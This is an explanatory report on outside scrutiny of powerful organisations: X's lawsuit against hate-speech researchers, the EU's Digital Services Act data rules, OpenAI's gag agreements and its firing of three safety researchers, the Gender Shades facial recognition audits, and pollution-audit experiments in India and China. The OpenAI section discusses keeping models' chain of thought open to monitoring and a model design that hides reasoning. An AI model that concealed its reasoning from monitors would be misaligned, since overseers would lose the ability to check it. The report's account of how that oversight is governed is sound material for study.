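X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its data feed in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. In July of that year it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports of rising hate speech on the platform. X's stated complaint was that the group had obtained data by scraping posts in breach of X's terms and by using another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X claimed that the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens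 of millions of dollars.

In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit under a California law against lawsuits that target speech. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. X had avoided suing for defamation, which would have required it to argue that the reports were false, but it sought damages largely for advertisers' reactions to them. X said it would appeal.

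The lawsuit did not silence the group it targeted, which continued to publish, and the ruling gave its criticism more publicity. But in a 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, other researchers described more than 100 projects on X that they had cancelled, suspended or moved to another platform, and most respondents feared that X would sue them. The lawsuit cannot account for all of these changes, because the price of X's data was also a cause. Price remains an obstacle. NetLab UFRJ estimates costs of $72,500 under the rates that X introduced in 2026, and found the work unfeasible anyway because X limits customers to reading two million posts a month.

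Dismissing a lawsuit does not bring back a study that a cautious university cancelled the year before. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether hate speech has fallen or fewer people are counting it.

### A legal right to the data

European lawmakers were discussing a remedy before any of these disputes became public. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to data. The Commission's first draft, from December 2020, covered only vetted academics, who had to request data through a regulator. The final law of 2022 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualified researchers use data that is already public. Researchers at nonprofits qualify, as AlgorithmWatch had urged after its project ended.

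Getting non-public data takes longer. A researcher must apply to a national regulator, show that she is independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data and promise to publish her results free of charge. Her study must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. If the regulator approves, the platform must hand over the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to agree. An AI developer, by contrast, makes its own decision about whether to withhold records from an evaluator on similar grounds.

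This part of the law became usable only in October 2025, once the Commission had finished the detailed rules. The right to public data was in force earlier but weak in practice. Tech Policy Press' *What Does CrowdTangle's Demise Signal for Data Access Under the DSA?* found in 2024 that many platforms' programmes accepted only people at academic institutions, which excluded journalists and campaigners. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making it too difficult for researchers to get public data. In December it issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for obstructing researchers and for violations involving its blue verification badges and its advert archive.

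The fine is small for a company of X's size and came more than two years after X had started charging for its data. But the Commission objected to X's ban on researchers collecting public data themselves, including by scraping. Facebook had used a similar rule against NYU and AlgorithmWatch. A European researcher who receives a warning like AlgorithmWatch's can now cite the law and complain to a regulator. NetLab's researchers gain much less, because the Act does not oblige any platform to help them study Brazil's elections.

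Article 40 also covers data and not people. It does nothing for an employee whose knowledge comes from her job.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and subpoenas

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo refused. After Vox reported the clauses, Sam Altman said that he had not known of them and was embarrassed, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company released most former staff from the promise.

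OpenAI apparently never had to carry out the threat. Outsiders could not see this suppression, because they could not tell a former employee who kept quiet under the agreement from one who had nothing to say.

A few weeks later, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the signatories gave few details and said that confidentiality agreements still prevented them from voicing their concerns. Readers therefore had very little with which to judge a serious accusation. Senators then sent their own letter asking whether OpenAI observed the ban on retaliation that it imposed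 on its suppliers, according to the text published by Senator Schatz's office.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, several of which had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. It issued the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit Musk had brought over the plan. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the nonprofits, said a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena at home during dinner. It demanded his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. At the time, Encode was campaigning for a state AI safety bill that OpenAI had lobbied against. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its opponents. Encode denied taking money from Musk.

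Asking about funding is legitimate in a lawsuit, but the demand for messages about an unrelated bill is harder to explain. A subpoena can also do serious harm to a small group even if the group hands over no documents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog that also received a subpoena, said that insurers then declined to cover his organisation. OpenAI got no obvious benefit. The governor signed the bill in September 2025, and when Calvin told his story in October, Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that it did not look great.

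### Three dismissals in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak had been the Hugging Face investigators' technical contact, Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the attack, and Wang was a programme manager. Before joining, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve the chain of thought as a way of monitoring models. All three had expressed alarm in public. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so.

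Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of the sequence of events. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, and by August he and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject.

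On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff, looking for the source, called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

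OpenAI has defended the firings but given little detail. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had found a breach of trust beyond anything in their public letter. The company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and promised to stay forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that nobody had approved the use of Signal for this work, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

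The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put none of the reasons in writing. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for recruiting, had asked for the access to end almost a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. All three deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies having been The Information's source. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

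The two sides contradict each other most directly over METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI fired him for the way he communicated with METR, without telling him what he had said or when, although "talking to METR was my job". METR had contracted Greenblatt for the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak messaged him on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, so some of the messages under suspicion were part of work that OpenAI had assigned. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

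An outsider cannot settle who is right. OpenAI had a leak to investigate and good reason to worry about security. Former employees had complained for years that its internal controls were lax, and in October prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Using disappearing messages with a suspected leaker would bother most security teams, though Korbak calls it basic good practice in Silicon Valley. Because the messages disappear, the researchers may be unable to produce the ones that would clear them. But OpenAI has had weeks to describe the breach in general terms, without revealing secrets, and has not done so.

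OpenAI's record makes people less willing to trust it on this. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for taking a security warning to the board.

### What remaining staff and auditors lose

Whatever OpenAI's motive was, its remaining staff saw the company fire a man whose job was to talk to auditors, and by his account it fired him for how he talked to them. They do not know which messages were the problem, and unless someone tells them, the safest course is to say less to every auditor. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI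 fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in dispute with the company. Current employees had said almost nothing in public when thezvi wrote about the case, which could reflect fear or ordinary caution about a colleague's dismissal. Nobody has surveyed them. Still, the potential loss is large, because auditors can rarely tell from records what to look for. When OpenAI was deciding how much to show the Hugging Face investigators, Korbak argued internally that they would not get enough access. The investigators' next contact at the company may decide not to raise such concerns.

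The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts, and set clear rules on how staff could work with outside organisations. A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. OpenAI had taken up a report and cut off the people who wrote it within about a week, so it could endorse their advice without them there to check whether the company followed it.

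The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also feared that outsiders would get less access. That fear has more support, because that month's terms restrict which employees Apollo may talk to. The restriction is at least a clear rule, as the letter had requested. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Balesni as saying that auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access in his last week, and that no colleague could explain why they had to after Altman's pledge.

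The firings drew more scrutiny outside the company. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and asked that OpenAI keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. They sent 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its August reply to Casar.

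The warnings seem to have had no effect while they stayed inside the company, and they reached Congress through the press. OpenAI could ignore the Democrats' questions in November because the party was in the minority and could not compel an answer. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027 and will then have the power to subpoena.

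The dismissals may also make it harder for OpenAI to recruit. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public criticism of AI companies works partly because the companies fear their staff will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. If he is right, the colleagues whom the firings frightened into silence are also the people whose departure would hurt OpenAI most.

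## Public audits of commercial facial recognition

The researchers whom Facebook cut off had depended on accounts and tools that it controlled. Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research needed much less from the companies they studied. In 2017 they tested facial analysis software through services that its makers offered to any developer, and in 2018 they published the results, naming the makers.

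### What Gender Shades measured

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification, in which software labels a photographed face as male or female. Police use facial recognition for a different task, matching a face to a particular person.

The photo sets researchers normally used for testing could hide errors. In one that the US government had released as geographically diverse, nearly 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so software could fail on those women and still score high on average.

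Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where many members were women and where most people's skin was either much darker or much lighter than average. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker, then split both groups by gender. Each of the four subgroups made up between 21% and 30% of the set.

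"Gender Shades" tested gender classifiers from Microsoft and IBM because both companies had large market shares. It added Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier studies had found that systems developed in Western and Asian countries each tended to do better on their own populations. None of the three companies' documentation gave its classifier's accuracy on a standard gender test.

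| Error rate, spring 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM could truthfully have advertised its software as nearly 88% accurate on these photographs, although it misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women.

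The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking only at South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent portraits and both lighter and darker members. The pattern was much the same, and every error that Microsoft's software made there was on a darker-skinned woman. They did not conclude that skin colour alone was the cause, since it might go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training photographs. As outsiders, they could not examine those photographs to find out.

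### Private notice, then names

On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed, and told them when it would become public. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018 and named all three. The companies had about seven weeks' notice, similar to the advance warning software makers get under coordinated disclosure. Attackers have little to exploit in a biased classifier, so the delay mainly gave the companies time to prepare a response.

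IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Buolamwini presented its updated results alongside her own at the conference where she introduced the study. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190, so both updated their software months after the press had named them.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) argue in *Actionable Auditing* that naming several competitors at once helped, because each company knew how its rivals had scored and did not want to be left behind. In its four-company pilot, METR instead tried not to invite comparisons between developers.

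Gebru, one of the two auditors, worked for Microsoft, which had the lowest overall error rate of the audited companies. But the paper listed her affiliation on its first page, and she and her co-author described the photo set fully enough for anyone to rebuild it and check Microsoft's score.

### Named and unnamed companies

On 21 August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs, which they had not given to any company. They also tested Amazon and a small face recognition company called Kairos, neither of which Gender Shades had named.

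| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies had improved most on the groups for which their software had been least accurate. The two unnamed companies performed about as well as the named ones had a year earlier.

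Lecture slides from Penn HCI sum this up as the contacted companies improving and the others not. The claim about the others is unsupported, because nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Both companies may have been improving quickly from a worse start, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged. They also had not picked the two companies at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the audit had probably already influenced Kairos.

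The better evidence that the audit caused the repairs is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates. Face++ is harder to judge because the researchers searched only English-language statements and found little from the company.

The new scores also don't show that the software had become fair in general, because a company could have tuned its product to portraits like these. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on matching one photograph of a face to another. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The named companies had repaired gender classification, but much of the industry still had a similar fault in face matching, which can lead to an arrest.

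### What the companies gained

The audit showed the companies where their software failed, at no charge, and gave them a reason to advertise their improvements. IBM reported that its new software was wrong about 3.46% of darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while the auditors had counted every answer. The software had improved by both measures, but a customer who read only IBM's announcement would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

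IBM and Microsoft both attributed their improvements largely to better training data. IBM also assembled a new dataset, Diversity in Faces, from photographs that users had posted on the image-sharing site Flickr under licences that allow reuse. This response to a complaint about fairness led to a new complaint about consent, because the licences covered the photographs but the people in them had never agreed to have their faces used to develop facial recognition.

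### The case against a more accurate system

Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser, objected to this kind of repair before Gender Shades came out. *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) responded to a talk in which Buolamwini described wearing a white mask so that software would detect her face. Hassein sympathised with her but asked who would benefit from software that could reliably identify Black people.

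Hassein expected the police and other powerful institutions to control any facial recognition system large enough to matter. About half of American adults were already in a police face database, and Baltimore's police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. He thought every gain in accuracy would help these institutions track Black people, while errors at least made some people harder to find. He wanted campaigners to demand a ban on police use, and programmers to work on ways of fooling the software.

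But an inaccurate system protects people only if the police know not to trust it. Morales and Gutierrez (2026), in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, recount how Robert Williams spent 30 hours in jail in Detroit because of a false match, and how the city's police arrested Porcha Woodruff at home when she was eight months pregnant. Hassein was asking for a ban, however, so he did not need to show that inaccurate software was better than accurate software. His argument is strongest as a warning to campaigners, because a company can respond to a complaint about error rates by retraining its software on new data, which leaves the police with a more useful tool.

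Raji and Buolamwini accepted much of this. They wrote that smaller gaps in accuracy do not reduce the threat to privacy or the potential for abuse, and that justice would require changes in how governments regulate the technology and how companies develop it. Buolamwini also opposed its use by police. They replied that, in practice, the evidence of error helped people who wanted restrictions. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies, including the FBI. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville restricted or banned the technology, although local campaigns also contributed to those decisions.

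At a meeting on 5 February 2026, Milwaukee's police admitted that they were still using facial recognition, without any internal procedures. The department banned it the next day. Amanda Merkwae of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Wisconsin had stressed false arrests and racial bias, which a better product might reduce. Bree Spencer, one of the commissioners who oversee the police, said the community's opposition would decide the matter for her even if the technology were "the best thing ever", so better software would not have answered her objection.

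### June 2020

Within four days, the three large American companies in the two audits all announced limits on supplying facial recognition to police. On 8 June 2020 IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its service, Rekognition, and said it hoped Congress would pass rules in that time. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed it.

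Microsoft, Amazon and IBM gave up little by restricting sales to police. TRT World's *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in banning face-recognition sales to police* points out that less familiar companies such as NEC and Idemia dominated government contracts, and that Microsoft had no American police departments as facial recognition customers. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the announcements but called them late. According to Fortune (2020), he also asked Microsoft to stop backing state bills that he thought would legitimise and expand police use. If he was right about the bills, the pledge earned Microsoft goodwill while the company lobbied for rules that would suit it.

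The protests explain the timing. George Floyd, a Black man, had died during an arrest in Minneapolis two weeks before IBM's announcement. The company's letter named him and two other Black people whose killings had caused outrage, according to ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Amazon's statement did not mention racial bias or any audit, and its only explanation was that Congress seemed ready to act.

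Raji and Buolamwini's audit had embarrassed Amazon but had not changed its sales policy, although the company had known for more than a year how badly its software did in the test. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, had still defended police use of Rekognition in February, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* adds that the company never conceded that the software was racially biased.

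But anger about police violence could have led technology companies to do other things, such as donate money. They stopped selling this product partly because shareholders, civil rights groups and politicians had spent two years pointing to evidence that it failed on darker-skinned people. Gender Shades was a prominent part of that evidence, alongside the ACLU's test of Rekognition and earlier research on police databases. The audit's clearest effect independent of the protests is the repairs of 2018, which came two years earlier.

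### What became of the pledges

IBM apparently took its letter off its website in early 2022, according to TechSpot. The following year it won a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office, covering matching for passports, visas, immigration controls and police investigations. Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, described this as a return to the market. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* reports accusations that the contract breaks the 2020 promise. IBM had promised to stop selling "general purpose" recognition, which arguably allows a system built for one customer. But it had also promised not to provide facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and that is harder to reconcile with a system that police can search.

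Amazon's moratorium remains in place, but it is narrower than the announcement suggested. In May 2021 the company extended it until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). As of May 2026, the terms of AWS, its cloud business, barred police departments from comparing faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that the wording about criminal investigations first appeared in archived copies of the terms from 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement.

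The same terms set rules for "law enforcement agencies" that compare faces in criminal investigations, which would be pointless if the ban covered all of them. The US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, but said the purpose was to find items such as weapons in images. Amazon told Computer Weekly that this did not violate the moratorium.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in Missouri after police searched a face database with a blurry image of a masked attacker. The attack took place six months after the moratorium began. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that Gatlin added AWS to his lawsuit in August 2026, alleging that the search had used Rekognition. AWS replied that its terms forbid this, but that it does not look at customers' content without their agreement and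 so does not know exactly what the police did. If Gatlin is right, the moratorium did not keep him out of jail, though Amazon could still cite it in its defence.

The moratorium does not cover armies. The Guardian reported that an Israeli military department uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in 2024 to use Rekognition. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* contrasts this with Microsoft, which investigated allegations of Israeli military surveillance in 2025. Microsoft checked its own financial records and emails, without reading the customer's files, and then disabled some services. Amazon could presumably make similar checks on police customers, though its contract with Israel reportedly restricts what it can do there.

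In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition and withdrew features that infer sensitive attributes from a face. In 2024 it banned American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition, according to Quartz.

### Auditing without permission

Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the companies' consent. The portraits were on government websites and the software was available to developers, so no company could choose the questions or redact the answers the way OpenAI did with the Hugging Face investigators. The auditors took a legal risk, because testing a product in ways its terms do not allow can lead to a lawsuit or a claim under American anti-hacking law.

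The audits were also limited to what a customer could see. They could measure how often the software was wrong, but not how a police force used it or whether anyone checked a match before making an arrest. Gatlin's lawyers learned how police had handled his case from body camera footage that the defence obtained through the criminal proceedings.

The companies' later restrictions may make an audit like Gender Shades harder to repeat. Researchers who want to test Microsoft's facial recognition must now ask the company for access. IBM withdrew the service the auditors tested, and developers cannot simply sign up to try the system it is building for the Home Office.

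## Two field experiments on pollution monitoring in India and China

Raji and Buolamwini could not be certain that naming IBM, Microsoft and Face++ led to the repairs, because they had not picked the companies at random. Economists who study pollution have avoided this problem by dividing factories into groups at random, changing how outsiders monitored some of the groups, and comparing the results. An experiment in Gujarat, India, changed who controlled the auditor, and one in China changed who could see a complaint.

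### Auditors whom the factory chose and paid

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Many factories that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court tried to keep auditors honest by requiring them to renew their certificates every two years, barring them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and making false reports grounds for losing a certificate.

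These rules failed, as regulators, auditors and factories all agreed. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200. Factories paid about $480 on average, but proper sampling at a textile factory cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the reports, and lost.

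Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's cooperation. Their sample was all 473 factories that came under this scheme around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most of them made textiles. The economists randomly chose 233 of these factories and made four changes to their audits in 2009 and 2010:

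1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor had been.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings.

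The other 240 factories went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to some of these factories as well, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution under both arrangements.

At factories that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of readings of dust and soot in boiler smoke were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to look compliant but not so low as to look suspicious.

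| Share of soot readings just under the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

The engineers also found more factories far below the limit than the auditors did. An auditor who was only protecting his client would have had no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier. More likely, some auditors wrote down a plausible number because it was cheaper than measuring.

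Under the old arrangement, about 29% of the auditors' readings across all the pollutants falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to do this. Some false reporting continued, since they still reported suspiciously many soot readings just under the limit.

The researchers could also check whether the new arrangement had merely attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the factories that could not choose them, which indicates that an auditor's honesty depends partly on who can reward or dismiss him. The estimate is less certain when the researchers compare each reading with the engineers'. Agarwal and colleagues had found a similar effect when federal and state examiners rated the same banks differently.

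### Which factories cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Factories under the new arrangement polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group strongly influenced the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reason to think the high readings were genuine.

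The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The worst polluters had cut their emissions a great deal, but often not enough to comply, and factories slightly over the limit had done little. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories at least once. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat to the dirtiest factories but only a minor one to the others.

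### Why the four changes cannot be separated

The researchers introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each of them contributed. The 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. The researchers also expected some of the changes to fail alone. An auditor who got a higher fee but no checks could keep the money and invent the numbers as before. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor whom engineers sometimes checked would still gain from a reputation for leniency. An auditor whom the researchers assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to take samples.

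The bonuses began only in the second year, which gives some evidence of their effect. Pollution readings in the auditors' reports jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, relative to the comparison group. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else that changed for these factories at the start of 2010 could have caused the jump. They could more confidently rule out the idea that auditors became honest because they had more money, since the same audit firms were still reporting lower pollution elsewhere.

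This is a reason for caution about copying only part of the reform. Caroline Siegel-Singh's proposed common pool for AI evaluators resembles the second change. If developers could still choose among the evaluators in the pool, they could choose the lenient ones, and we could learn little from the Gujarat experiment about whether the pool worked. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledged that the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

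### Public and private complaints in China

The Gujarat regulator needed honest auditors because it did not know how much the factories were polluting. China's regulators already had this information for the country's largest industrial polluters, which have automatic meters that send hourly readings to the authorities. Anyone can look up the readings online. Even so, more than a third of these companies broke a pollution limit at some point in 2019.

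Local officials had reasons to let this happen. For *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues visited two city environmental bureaus and learned that politicians often told regulators not to hurt production and jobs. The regulators also knew that a protest over pollution could end their careers. They therefore tended to be lax with important companies until the public started to complain.

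From May to December 2020 the researchers tested the effects of complaints in an experiment covering all 24,620 companies with automatic meters, which produced over three quarters of China's industrial emissions. They randomly divided the companies into three groups. When a company in the first group broke a limit, volunteers from environmental organisations posted about it publicly on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental bureau. When a company in the second group broke a limit, a volunteer complained privately to the bureau or the company by direct message, government website or telephone. The researchers did not intervene in the third group. The private and public complaints had much the same wording.

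Some readings looked like violations only because a machine had stopped or a meter had malfunctioned, so graduate students checked each case before anyone complained. They confirmed 5,366 violations during the experiment, and the volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

| Compared with companies left alone | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on a given day | Down about 24% | Down about 62% |
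| Sulphur dioxide in chimney gas | No clear change | Down 12.2% |
| Organic pollution in wastewater | No clear change | Down 3.7% |

These figures cover every company in each group, including the many that never broke a limit and so never received a complaint. Almost all of the improvement came from companies that had broken a limit in the weeks before the experiment. The researchers had joined some inspections and seen that most large polluters already owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy. These companies could fix the problem the same day, which helps to explain why a five-minute complaint had such a large effect.

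In the Chinese experiment, it made no detectable difference whether volunteers complained privately to the company or to its regulator. But a company that received a private call knew that its regulator could see the same readings and send an inspector, so the experiment does not show how companies would respond to private complaints if no regulator existed.

### What ten likes could do

The researchers hired a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the public posts. The other posts averaged fewer than one like or share. The local bureaus replied to about 15% of ordinary posts and were roughly 40% more likely to reply to the promoted ones. Replies to promoted posts were twice as long and over 60% more likely to show that inspectors had visited the company the post was about.

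The promoted posts gave the bureaus no more evidence of pollution, so the extra effort must have been a response to visible support. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest. Their evidence on officials' careers also supports this conclusion, but less strongly because it does not come from random assignment. Before the experiment, bureau chiefs in the last three years of their five-year terms, when promotion was near, had tolerated more violations. They also responded more strongly once the public complaints began.

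The fake likes came from ten accounts belonging to a marketing company, and they were enough to get inspectors sent to a factory. The complaints in this experiment were accurate, because the students had checked them, but the bureaus were responding to likes that anyone could buy for very little, including a company that wanted to harass a competitor.

In half of the private Weibo messages, the volunteers threatened to take the matter to a higher level of government if the bureau did not resolve it, but this made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that the threat added nothing because higher officials could already see complaints through the national complaints system. Threats to contact newspapers also had no clear effect, although some of those estimates are imprecise.

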